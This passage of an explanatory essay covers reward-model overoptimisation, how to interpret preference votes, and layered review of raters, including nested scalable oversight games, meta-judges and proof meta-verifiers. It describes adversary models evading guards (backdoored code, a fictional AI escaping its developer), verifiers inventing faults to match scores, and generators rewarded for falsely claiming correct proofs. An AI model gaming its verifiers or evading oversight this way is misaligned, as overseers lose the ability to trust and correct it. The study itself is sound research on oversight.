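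Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage builds up. Human ratings were too expensive for the purpose, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. Its "gold" scores counted as the truth by definition. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model, the proxy, and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's own score kept climbing. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

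Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting system. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised system and the starting one. The constant α reflects how fast optimisation raises the gold score early on, and β how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Both depend on the proxy's size and its data. Under best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. If, for illustration, α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

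They also showed that independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy's score can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the true score plus this kind of noise, optimisation would partly select for noise, but the true score would keep rising. With equal amounts of signal and noise, it would rise half as fast as the proxy's. A fall requires worse errors, such as ones concentrated in unusual answers. The true score fell even though the labels were noise-free and perfectly repeatable, since they always favoured the answer with the higher gold-model score.

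Later work has extended the result and revised part of it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that don't use a separate reward model, when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for length didn't fix overoptimization in these methods and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues found that more data helps but had no clean formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the developer allows. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Log M explained 99.0%, so the slow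 growth is more certain than the exact formula. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √log M by only about 40%. The pattern roughly held when random noise changed a third of the labels.

Both sets of experiments treat the labelling model's preferences as the truth. They measure how accurately a proxy copies its rater, so a proxy could score perfectly by copying a rater that prefers flattery. More ratings, or less noisy ones, can make the copy more accurate. Whether the rater was right is a separate question, and answering it first requires knowing what a rating means.

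### What a vote is evidence of

To learn values from votes, a developer must assume some link between the two. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared two candidates for the case where people compare short clips of behaviour. The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards collected during the clip. Their alternative is that people prefer the clip with the lower regret, meaning the one whose actions fell less far short of the best available. When actions have predictable results,

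regret = V(start) − (rewards collected + V(end))

where V is the most reward obtainable from a given position.

In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash. The other shows a car that is about to hit the wall but escapes with a scrape. If a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape −1, the first clip has a partial return of 0 and the second −1, so the first scores higher even though its car is about to crash. The regret of the first is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100, because the driver went from a safe position to an unavoidable crash. The regret of the second is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0, because a scrape was the best outcome still possible. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip, so a learner that assumed they were judging by partial return would misinterpret their choices.

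Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited votes based on regret reveal which behaviour is best, while votes based on partial return sometimes don't. In one of their cases, a gamble is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10, and declining it earns nothing. Someone who judges clips by their outcomes ranks winning above declining and declining above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11. If raters sometimes err, and err more often when the rewards are close, the share of votes each clip receives can show whether the gamble is worth taking, which votes from error-free raters can't.

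The researchers then collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had learned the rules of a small delivery game. The regret model assigned an average probability of about 57% to the choices people made, compared with 54% for the partial return model and 50% for guessing. The advantage is modest, and with enough preferences both models led to near-optimal play. The regret model also requires raters to recognise the best option, which Knox and colleagues expect to be less true where raters lack expertise.

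Business advice raises the same question. If a reckless plan happens to make money, a rater who judges by outcomes may favour the answer that praised it, while a rater who judges by the quality of the decision may favour the one that warned against it. Their votes mean different things, but a vote alone does not show which standard the rater used.

### The same votes, opposite wishes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the extreme case of this problem, in which the learner already knows a person's whole policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, so no further observation could add anything. They split the policy π into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions with whatever skill or bias she has. A pair fits if p(R) = π. Many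 pairs fit the same policy, even one as simple as a rater always voting for the answer that names the flaw in a plan.

| What she wants | How she chooses | Her vote | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: warnings are worth 1, praise −1 | Picks the answer worth most to her | Warning | Warnings |
| −R: praise is worth 1, warnings −1 | Picks the answer worth least to her | Warning | Praise |
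| 0: she doesn't care | Picks warnings whatever she wants | Warning | Anything |

The second row describes a perfectly anti-rational person. The same construction works for any policy. If −p is the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative, then (−p)(−R) = p(R). So if the pair (p, R) fits all of someone's behaviour, (−p, −R) does too. Votes on a flawed plan would have reduced the confusion between accuracy, politeness and length, but no observation of her behaviour can separate R from −R.

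Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair, and show that choosing the simplest pair doesn't help. Reversing two signs takes very little code, so the opposite pair is about as simple as the original. They also conjecture that a sensible account of a human is more complex than the empty ones like the third row, because it must include every bias and its strength, even why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. All such comparisons depend on the programming language, but the reversed pair remains a problem in any language where a minus sign takes little code.

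Breaking the tie requires an assumption about people that doesn't come from observing them. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and they infer that people must share some, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Standard reward models also contain one. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that the answer with the higher score gets more than half the votes, which rules out the anti-rational rater from the start. The theorem therefore shows that learning from people depends partly on assumptions, not that it must fail.

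Few people worry about anti-rational raters, but less extreme versions of the puzzle are common. Suppose 70 of 100 people vote for X, a flattering answer. They may want praise and have chosen well, or they may want sound advice and some of them were swayed by X's warm tone. The votes fit both explanations. The first review panel in effect assumed the second explanation when it struck out votes swayed by tone.

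### Does reviewing the votes break the tie?

Reviewing is also human behaviour, so it becomes part of the policy that the learner has to explain. Suppose a rater votes for X and later tells a panel that the tone swayed her. She may want sound advice and be reporting her lapse honestly, or she may enjoy praise and be saying what sounds respectable. Both explanations fit her vote and her review, as does the double reversal of signs. A third level of review would only extend the policy again. Armstrong and Mindermann consider using people's own assessments of their rationality, but reject this as a simple solution. They write that such assessments are "contingent and variable" and can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

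Yet a weak assumption about reviewers can go a long way. Say a developer wants to decide between two hypotheses about what reviewers value in advice, "accuracy is what counts" and "politeness is what counts". Twenty reviewers each see two answers with the same content, one more polite than the other, and say whether the polite one is better advice. Fourteen say it isn't. Assume that all the reviewers hold the same standard and answer independently, and that each answer matches that standard with probability q. The evidence then favours accuracy over politeness by a factor of

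(q / (1 − q))^(14 − 6)

If q is 0.7, the factor is about 880. Even at q = 0.55, where reviewers are barely better than chance, it is 5, and more reviewers would raise it. At q = 0.5, the reviews provide no evidence either way. At q = 0.3, where reviewers usually say the opposite of what they hold, the same 14 answers favour politeness by 880 to 1. The reviews can therefore provide strong evidence, but which side it favours depends on what we assume about q.

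The assumption can also fail, less obviously, if people tend to say that politeness shouldn't matter whether or not it matters to them. Then 14 such answers are equally likely under both hypotheses, and the factor is 1 however many reviewers take part. The developer needs reviewers to reject politeness more often when they don't value it than when they do. This modest requirement is probably met for many kinds of fault, but the developer can't establish this from the reviews alone. Cases where the developer already knows the answer could help estimate q. Whether a system could learn for itself how to interpret feedback is a further question.

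### What a review can contribute

Given an assumption like this, reviews can add information that more votes of the same kind would not. The clearest case is when a review suggests a new contrast to test. In the business-plan example, suppose a reviewer notices that the winning answers were always longer, and the developer then asks raters to compare two answers that differ only in length. If they call it a tie, c must be 0. If they also call a tie between two answers that differ only in politeness, b must be 0, which leaves a = 2. More votes on the original pairs could not have determined these values. The raters' verdicts on the new pairs are ordinary first-order feedback, and the reviewer helps by identifying which pairs to ask about. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) automates a similar idea by selecting the ties that most affect a model's reliance on misleading features, and reports that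 training on ties reduces this reliance overall. A human reviewer could still add something because many existing corrections rely on fixed rules or a prewritten list of shortcuts, as *DynaCF* (2026) points out.

If raters prefer the longer answer even when nothing else differs, then length matters to them, but their preference doesn't show whether it should. A reviewer who says to discount length is adding a standard that may be good but was not in the votes.

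Flagged errors are useful because they can bring in evidence from outside the ratings. For example, someone can check the claim "This answer overstates the size of the market" against market data. Stated reasons are harder to use. A reason can identify the value behind a vote, which the models in Ashkinaze and colleagues' test rarely inferred on their own. But participants in Wu's experiment gave sensible reasons for choices they had never made, so a developer can't assume that q is high for stated reasons.

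Reviews also cover only the features that someone thought to examine, and a system that trains against the corrected reward model can still find others. It is unknown how quickly reviews would push back the point of overoptimisation. Aouad and colleagues' law of slow returns assumes that the developer picks comparisons without any knowledge of the rewards, and they leave the case where earlier results guide the choice to future work. Reviewers who pick comparisons to expose a suspected fault might do better than the law predicts, but only for faults that they notice more reliably than the raters did.

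## Is it easier to check a judgement than to make one?

A reviewer can correct a rater's mistake, but can also overturn a judgement that was right. Let p be the probability that a first-order judgement is right, s the probability that the reviewer keeps a right judgement, and t the probability that the reviewer corrects a wrong one. After the review,

accuracy = ps + (1 − p)t

Review helps only if it fixes more errors than it introduces, which means that (1 − p)t must exceed p(1 − s).

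Suppose raters are right 70% of the time and reviewers keep 95% of the right judgements. If the reviewers also correct half of the wrong ones, accuracy rises from 70% to 81.5%. If they share the raters' bias and correct only a tenth, accuracy falls to 69.5%, which is worse than no review. To break even, reviewers must correct about 12% of the wrong judgements.

The same condition means that review does harm if the raters are already accurate enough. Review helps only while p is below t/(1 − s + t), which is 0.91 for the reviewers who correct half the errors and 0.67 for those who correct a tenth. If raters are right 95% of the time, even the better reviewers would lower accuracy to 93%, because with so few errors to correct they would spoil more judgements than they fixed. Snorkel AI, which sells training data and so has a commercial interest in the subject, similarly warns that a model judging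 another model may invent a flaw in a correct answer to an easy question.

### People reviewing other people

A common justification for RLHF is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) propose that criticising a critique is also easier than writing the critique, and that each further level is easier again. In their example, reviewing a long mathematical proof from scratch is hard, but someone who reads a critique of it already knows which steps matter.

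They tested this on 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of whom had worked full-time labelling data. Each task had 64 multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. One person answered a question and explained the answer. At the next level, a person read two such answers, criticised them, and gave an answer of their own. A critique of critiques worked the same way, except that the person read two critiques as well as the two original answers. Two of the tasks had a third level of critique. Each person had up to 20 minutes per question.

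The table gives accuracy, average minutes spent and average confidence on a five-point scale.

| Task | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% / 18.4 / 3.07 | 58.1% / 17.0 / 3.25 | 60.9% / 15.8 / 3.52 | 67.2% / 14.2 / 3.77 |
| Mathematics | 66.3% / 14.6 / 3.20 | 82.5% / 14.6 / 3.86 | 90.6% / 15.5 / 3.98 | 93.8% / 14.1 / 4.03 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% / 17.8 / 3.82 | 78.7% / 13.9 / 4.03 | 84.4% / 10.3 / 4.08 | not tested |
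| Figure puzzles | 65.0% / 16.7 / 3.89 | 75.0% / 16.0 / 4.21 | 79.7% / 15.0 / 4.31 | not tested |
| Civil-service exam | 69.7% / 16.3 / 3.83 | 84.4% / 15.5 / 4.03 | 85.9% / 12.6 / 4.03 | not tested |

Evaluators were more accurate at every level, and they were usually faster and more confident. The gains were smaller after the first level. The first critique added 11.4 percentage points on average, and the critique of critiques added another 4.6. The third level added 6.3 points in English and 3.1 in mathematics, or four and two questions out of 64.

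"Easier" here describes the work of the last person in the chain, who needed about as long as someone answering alone. But four other people had already worked on the question by the time a critique of critiques began. The accuracy figures measure whether the last person answered the exam question correctly, which isn't quite the same as judging the critiques correctly. Someone who ignored both critiques and solved the problem from scratch would get full credit.

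### Would a vote have done as well?

A critique of critiques takes about five people's work, so it should be compared with other ways of using five people, as Wen and colleagues did. On average across the five tasks, one person answering alone was right 64.3% of the time, and a critique of critiques was right 80.3% of the time. A majority vote over five independent answers scored 75.8%, so asking more people accounts for 11.5 of the 16 points gained. A vote over critiques, with the same total effort, scored 78.8%, so the critique of critiques did better by about one question in 64.

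Depending on the task, the critique of critiques beat the better of these two votes by 0 to 4 points. The third level beat the best equal-effort vote by 3.9 points in English and 2.6 in mathematics. With so few questions, leads this small could easily be chance. The reviewers did more than count the answers they saw, since a simple tally of those answers would have scored 3 to 9 points lower. But most of the improvement seems achievable without reviews of reviews.

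Voting raises accuracy when the right answer is the most popular one and lowers it when it isn't, a difference these averages don't show. Suppose the warning, Y, is the right choice in the business-plan example, so each rater has a 30% chance of being right. A majority of five raters would be right only 16% of the time. Reviewers who keep 95% of right judgements and correct half of the wrong ones would raise accuracy from 30% to 64%. Review can help most on questions where most raters make the same mistake, provided the reviewers don't make it too. Wen and colleagues don't report results for those questions separately, so their experiment can't show whether reviewers avoid the mistake.

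### People reviewing a model's reviews of itself

Critiques written by an AI system could make review much less work. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) found that people spotted flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's critique. The critiques therefore raised t in the accuracy condition, but the finding doesn't show how often they led people to reject good summaries.

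Wen and colleagues took this further by having a model answer a question, criticise its own answers, and then criticise its critiques. A person read the result and gave a final answer. The questions came from harder parts of a mathematics exam and from an exam for English majors, where the models usually did better than the people. The models were the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The cells again give accuracy, minutes and confidence, with the accuracy of the AI output under review in brackets.

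| Task and model | Person alone | Reviewing answers | Reviewing critiques | Reviewing critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% / 23.2 / 2.19 | 53.1% (46.1%) / 22.9 / 2.58 | 56.3% (47.7%) / 23.9 / 3.16 | 54.7% (50.8%) / 16.6 / 3.11 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% / 23.2 / 2.19 | 68.8% (63.3%) / 25.4 / 3.38 | 70.3% (61.7%) / 21.3 / 3.63 | 65.6% (64.1%) / 22.9 / 3.47 |
| English, 7B | 34.4% / 22.4 / 3.23 | 59.4% (52.3%) / 17.6 / 3.75 | 67.2% (61.7%) / 18.1 / 3.77 | 64.1% (64.8%) / 16.5 / 3.80 |
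| English, 72B | 34.4% / 22.4 / 3.23 | 67.2% (65.6%) / 16.6 / 3.88 | 64.1% (65.6%) / 15.5 / 3.86 | 71.9% (68.0%) / 16.9 / 3.81 |

The large jump from the first column to the second mostly reflects access to a model that does better on the exam than people do. Someone who copied the larger model's mathematics answers without checking them would have gone from 43.8% to 63.3%. The person's own contribution is the margin over the AI output under review, which averaged 5.3 points for answers, 5.3 for critiques and 2.2 for critiques of critiques. In two of the twelve comparisons, people did slightly worse than that output.

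Accuracy was also lower at the third level of critique than at the second in three of the four settings. If each set again had 64 questions, the drops amount to one to three questions, which is too few to show that a third level does harm. Still, the drops make it hard to claim that accuracy keeps rising. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. On the English questions with the smaller model, people were most confident at the last level, where they were less accurate than one level earlier.

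### Models reviewing models

When the models did all the reviewing, the results were weaker. In an early version of the paper, Wen and colleagues found that most models struggled to improve on their first answers by criticising them, at any level. A later version superseded these AI-only results, but the early figures are still useful because they come close to measuring s and t directly. On difficult questions, the researchers recorded how often a model reached the right answer after reading two right inputs, two wrong ones, or one of each.

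When both inputs were right, Qwen2.5 14B was right at least 97% of the time at every level of critique. It was right less than 2% of the time when both were wrong, and 52% to 56% of the time when only one was right. Gemma2 9B, a smaller model from Google, gave a right answer from two wrong inputs 13.6% of the time at the first level and 2.7% at the third. These models rarely supplied a right answer that neither input contained, and they were mediocre at choosing between a right answer and a wrong one.

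Suppose a model answers questions of this kind correctly 30% of the time, and its errors are independent. Two answers are then both right 9% of the time and both wrong 49% of the time, and one is right and the other wrong 42% of the time. The first-level figures imply that accuracy after review would be about 33% for Qwen and 30% for Gemma. Assuming independence favours review, since two answers from the same model tend to share mistakes, and these reviewers almost never caught shared mistakes.

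Other models of that period varied. The Decoder's *Most AI models fail at self criticism* describes a test in which most models stopped improving or got worse after one round of feedback, while OpenAI's o1-mini improved for three rounds before levelling off. All of these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how well the best current ones review each other. They do show that it is worth measuring how often a newer model recovers when everything it reads is wrong.

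A reviewer may not need to be a better judge than whoever they are reviewing. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that critiques from a weak model improved a stronger model's answers on tests of reasoning and alignment. The weak model only had to point to a useful revision, and the stronger model wrote the answer. This supports the view that some checking is easier than doing the work. However, the gains depended heavily on the quality of the critiques, so a person or model has to tell good critiques from bad ones.

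### When each overseer must vouch for the next

The reviewers discussed so far were all about as capable as the people or models they reviewed, or slightly less so. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises earlier research in which weak models could judge stronger ones in some circumstances, but not when the gap in ability was too wide. One proposed solution is to cross the gap in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger model. At each stage a model judges a future judge, so the chain is a form of higher-order feedback on raters.

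Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this nested scalable oversight and estimate how often it would work. They treat each stage as a game between a guard and an adversary that tries to evade it, and give both players chess-style Elo scores:

P(guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

E_G is the guard's score at the game and E_H is the adversary's. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, rescaled so that a player 400 points ahead wins about 91% of the time.

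Skill at a particular game depends on general ability, which Engels and colleagues measure with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two models. In their model, small improvements in general ability don't raise a player's skill if the player is below some minimum. Above it, skill rises in a straight line with general ability until the player can't get any better at the game. They tested this on a simple counting game with a known winning strategy and found roughly the same pattern.

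A chain succeeds only if the guard wins every stage, so the probabilities of winning each stage multiply. In a series of reviews, a later reviewer can still repair an earlier mistake. This is harder in a chain because an untrustworthy model that gets through one stage becomes the overseer in the next.

Whether adding stages helps depends on which side has the advantage when guard and adversary are equally able. Suppose both gain one point of skill at the game for each point of general ability, and the final model is 1,000 points more able than the first trusted guard. If guards have a 500-point advantage at equal ability, a single stage leaves the adversary 500 points ahead, and oversight succeeds 5% of the time. With five stages of 200 points each, the guard is 300 points ahead in every stage and wins each with probability 0.85, so all five succeed 44% of the time. If neither side has an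 advantage at equal ability, one stage succeeds 0.3% of the time and five stages only 0.08%, because extra stages give the adversary more chances to win. Engels and colleagues prove that a single stage is best in this even case when both sides gain skill at the same rate.

They then had language models play four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret killer. In Debate, a judge reads two models arguing for opposite answers to a question and picks a side. In Backdoor Code, the guard inspects programs for hidden malicious behaviour, and in Wargames, the guard tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping its developer. From the results, the researchers calculated how often the best chain would succeed if the final model were 400 points more able than the first guard.

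| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge who flipped a coin would be right 50% of the time in debate, while chance success in the other games is close to zero, so debate's much higher estimate overstates its advantage. All four estimates fall as the gap widens, with debate approaching 50%.

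How each side improves also matters. In Debate and Wargames, greater ability helped guards but gave adversaries almost no advantage. In Backdoor Code, adversaries improved faster than guards because stronger models were better at writing backdoors that worked. Those working backdoors were no harder to detect than the ones weaker models wrote.

Engels and colleagues calculated these percentages from single stages and did not run a full chain. They assumed that the fitted lines continue without levelling off and that the stages are independent. Dependence could push the result either way. If one shared weakness caused every failure, five stages that each succeed 85% of the time would all succeed 85% of the time instead of 44%. If a model that passed one stage with a slight flaw made a worse guard at the next, the true figure would be lower than 44%. The adversaries were also following instructions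 to deceive, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might behave differently.

### Questions without an answer key

Wen and colleagues motivate their method with tasks such as business strategy, where the right answer can't be looked up quickly, but they tested it on exam questions with standard answers. Most of the nested-oversight games also had a fact to find, such as who the killer was or whether a program contained a backdoor. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act on their own, says that checking individual steps works well in mathematics, where each step has a verifiable answer, but that open-ended work often lacks such answers. It also says it is too early to rank this and other methods of supervising models in actual use.

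The results are therefore better evidence about factual errors than about disputes over values. Where there is no official answer, as in the kidney studies, p, s and t have no definite values. A developer could define the reviewer's verdict as the right answer, but then s and t both equal 1 and every review is perfect by definition, even one by someone who likes flattery. The rising confidence in Wen and colleagues' experiments is worrying for the same reason. A contested question has no answer key to show that a confident reviewer was wrong, so other people may have only the reviewer's confidence to go on. Reviewers of general rules for rating may also be unable to judge a rule in the abstract.

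Factual errors can also escape every level of review if the first level doesn't mention them. Suppose a business plan overstates its market and neither critic points this out. A reviewer who reads only the critiques has a manageable job but can't notice the omission. A reviewer who also studies the plan might notice it, but is then making a first-order judgement, with the difficulty that the critiques were supposed to remove. Wen and colleagues' reviewers could always see the original question, which avoids the worst of this problem for short exam questions. It would help less with a 200-page plan.

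Debate is meant to solve this by giving an opponent a reason to raise whatever the other side left out. An opponent can still lose to an obfuscated argument, one so tangled that nobody can find the mistake in it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites theoretical work on the conditions under which repeated debates stay reliable despite such arguments. Those conditions concern claims that are true or false, so they would apply to the size of the market but not to how gently an adviser should break the news.

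## What happens when models are trained on judgements of judgements?

A developer can also train a judge on a model's reviews of its judgements. A good reviewer would improve the judge, but a biased one would pass on its bias, and repeated training could amplify it. Researchers have tried this with everyday chatbot requests, where one model wrote the answers, judged them and reviewed the judgements, and with mathematical proofs, where experts labelled both the proofs and the reviews.

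### One model in three roles

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extends self-rewarding, a method in which a language model answers prompts, grades its own answers and trains on the grades. Self-rewarding aims to improve the answers but not the grading, so progress can stall, or the model can learn to exploit its own grading mistakes. The paper therefore adds a third role, so that the same model serves as an actor that answers, a judge that grades the answers, and a meta-judge that compares the gradings.

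They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards, and first trained it on human rankings of answers so that it could grade. After that they used no human ratings. Each round took 5,000 prompts and worked like this:

1. The actor writes seven answers to each prompt.
2. The judge grades each answer 11 times on a five-point scale, with reasons, and the researchers average the grades.
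3. A high-scoring answer and a low-scoring one form a pair that trains the actor.
4. For each prompt, the researchers pick the answer whose grades vary most. The meta-judge reads two gradings of that answer at a time and says which follows the grading rubric more accurately.
5. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these verdicts into a score for each grading. The best and worst gradings form a pair that trains the judge.

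There were four rounds, but the last two left out steps 4 and 5 and trained only the actor.

Step 3 includes a correction for the known bias towards long answers. Suppose the best of the seven answers averages 4.8 and the worst 3.8. With the setting used in the last round, every answer within 0.4 points of the best counts as equally good, and the shortest of these becomes the preferred answer. The longest answer within 0.4 points of the worst becomes the rejected one. The meta-judge also favoured long gradings, so the researchers discarded pairs in which the winning grading was too long.

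Training with the meta-judge raised the model's length-adjusted win rate from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. Self-rewarding with a length correction but no meta-judge reached 35.5%. On Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts, the final scores were 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without, each with a margin of error of about two points.

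The meta-judge may not account for the whole difference between the two systems. After three rounds they were only 0.6 points apart on AlpacaEval, and most of the final gap appeared in the fourth round, when neither system was training its judge. The better-trained judge was still grading in that round, so its benefit could have come late. But the two systems also used different length settings from the second round on. Moving the baseline's fourth-round setting closer to the other system's raised the baseline's win rate only to 35.8%, so the fourth-round setting alone doesn't explain the gap.

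### A taste for high scores

The meta-judge's biases grew quickly. When two gradings gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When the scores were equal, it chose the grading it saw first 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second. This position bias grew even though the researchers had shown the meta-judge every pair in both orders and reweighted the results to cancel it.

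By the second round, the meta-judge almost always preferred the judgement with the higher score, so its verdicts taught the judge little except to give higher scores. In the business-plan example, suppose the judge sometimes gives the flattering assessment a 3 and sometimes a 5. The meta-judge prefers the 5, so the judge learns to give 5s. The same happens with the assessment that names the flaw. Both scores rise towards the maximum, and the gap between them, which the actor learns from, shrinks. The judge's average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 over two rounds of judge training. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* lists this saturation among the method's limits, and says that position bias prevented further gains in the third round.

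The researchers also compared the judge's grades with human rankings of 580 answers.

| Stage | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Judge's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 25.5% | 63.2% |
| Round 1 | 27.9% | 57.7% |
| Round 2 | 32.7% | 66.6% |
| Round 3 | 35.5% | 63.4% |
| Round 4 | 39.4% | 63.0% |

According to GPT-4, the answers improved every round, but the judge ended up agreeing with people about as often as it had at the start. The researchers suggest that the model's answers had become less like the human-written ones in the test, which would make the test less relevant to the judge's work. The judge's agreement with GPT-4 on answers from the original Llama model did rise. On pairs the judge picked itself, agreement rose from 61.7% to 64.5%, but the baseline without a meta-judge reached 64.4%.

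Later studies found related biases. Silva and colleagues describe a study that tested whether meta-judges favour answers because of their position, length, displayed reasoning or a claim that most people prefer them. Using more judges made verdicts less sensitive to position, but adding a judge designed to be unbiased had little effect unless the meta-judge could recognise it and give it more weight. Cost also limits such experiments, since every extra judge and review requires running another model. Another study in the survey is based on only 350 judgements.

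### When a verifier invents faults

A mathematical proof is either valid or not, so judging one depends less on taste. A judge can still reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek describe encountering this problem while training a model to check proofs written in ordinary language.

They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor gaps 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. They then trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives a score. At first its reward was

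R = R_format · R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Here s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's. R_format is 1 if the verifier lays out its analysis as instructed and 0 if it doesn't.

The expert's score records how bad a proof is but not why, so a verifier can earn this reward without finding the real error. Suppose a proof divides by zero in step nine, and the expert gives it 0. A verifier that also gives 0, but identifies the error as being in step three, which is correct, still earns the full reward. Training can therefore produce a verifier that guesses scores well and makes up faults to justify them.

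To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues went back to the experts, who now scored the verifier's analyses. They checked whether the reported faults existed and whether those faults justified the score under the rubric. The researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these expert scores, and added its output to the verifier's reward:

R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta

Because the terms are multiplied, an analysis that the meta-verifier scores 0 gets no reward, even if the proof score is exactly right. The researchers also trained the verifier to do the meta-verifier's job alongside its own.

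On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier measured this quality, and its score was already part of the reward. Training should therefore raise the figure whether the analyses become more truthful or only better at getting high scores from the meta-verifier. Overoptimisation occurs in this setting. Expert scores for the same analyses would distinguish the two explanations, but Shao and colleagues report only the meta-verifier's scores for them.

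### Sorting real faults from false alarms

Invented faults matter more when a verifier checks the same proof many times. If each check has only a 10% chance of finding a subtle flaw, 64 independent checks have a 99.9% chance of finding it at least once. But if each check also has a 5% chance of inventing a fault in a sound proof, 64 checks have a 96% chance of raising at least one false alarm. More checking then helps only if something can separate the real faults from the invented ones.

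Shao and colleagues used meta-verification for this. They run several meta-verifications on each analysis that reports a fault, and accept or reject the analysis by majority. If enough accepted analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault is confirmed, the proof gets full marks. They discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling altogether. They report that its labels matched expert judgement well, but give no figure. Like any review of critiques, the method can't catch a flaw that every analysis misses.

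The same scores trained the model that writes the proofs. Left to assess its own work, this generator tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore had it write a proof and then an analysis of the proof, and rewarded both:

R = R_format · (0.76 · R_proof + 0.24 · R_score · R_meta)

R_proof is the verifier's score for the proof, R_score measures how closely the generator's own score for the proof matches the verifier's, and R_meta is the rating given to the generator's analysis of the proof. Suppose the verifier gives a fatally flawed proof a score of 0. If the generator's analysis identifies the flaw and explains it well, the reward is 0.24. If the analysis describes the proof as perfect, the reward is 0.

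Honesty earns the higher reward here only because the verifier noticed the flaw. Suppose the verifier misses it with probability f and scores the proof 1, and R_meta is 1 whatever the generator claims. Claiming perfection then earns f on average, and admitting the flaw earns 0.24 + 0.52f, so claiming perfection earns more when f is above one half. The formula rewards the generator for predicting the verifier's score, so it rewards honesty only when the verifier is usually right.

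The finished system did well by an independent standard, expert grading of its best proofs. It fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the top human score was 90. These results show that the whole system could write valid proofs, but not how much meta-verification contributed, because the system also had a strong base model and a great deal of computing power.

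### Does the extra level help?

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) kept meta-verification but gave the meta-verifier expert analyses to check against. Experts analysed 888 proofs written by models, and marked and explained the first fatal error in each invalid one. The meta-verifier, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, compares a verifier's analysis with the expert's. Its judgements matched human assessments 96.7% of the time.

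Without the expert's analysis, gpt-oss-120b was among the worst verifiers that Kong and colleagues tested. It rejected only 38.7% of invalid proofs, and only 32.0% with a satisfactory explanation. A weak judge can still be a reliable meta-judge when given the expert's analysis, because comparing two analyses is much easier than finding the error.

The benchmark also shows that correct verdicts often come with poor reasons. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs but gave a satisfactory explanation for only 55.1%. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with wrong or incomplete explanations.

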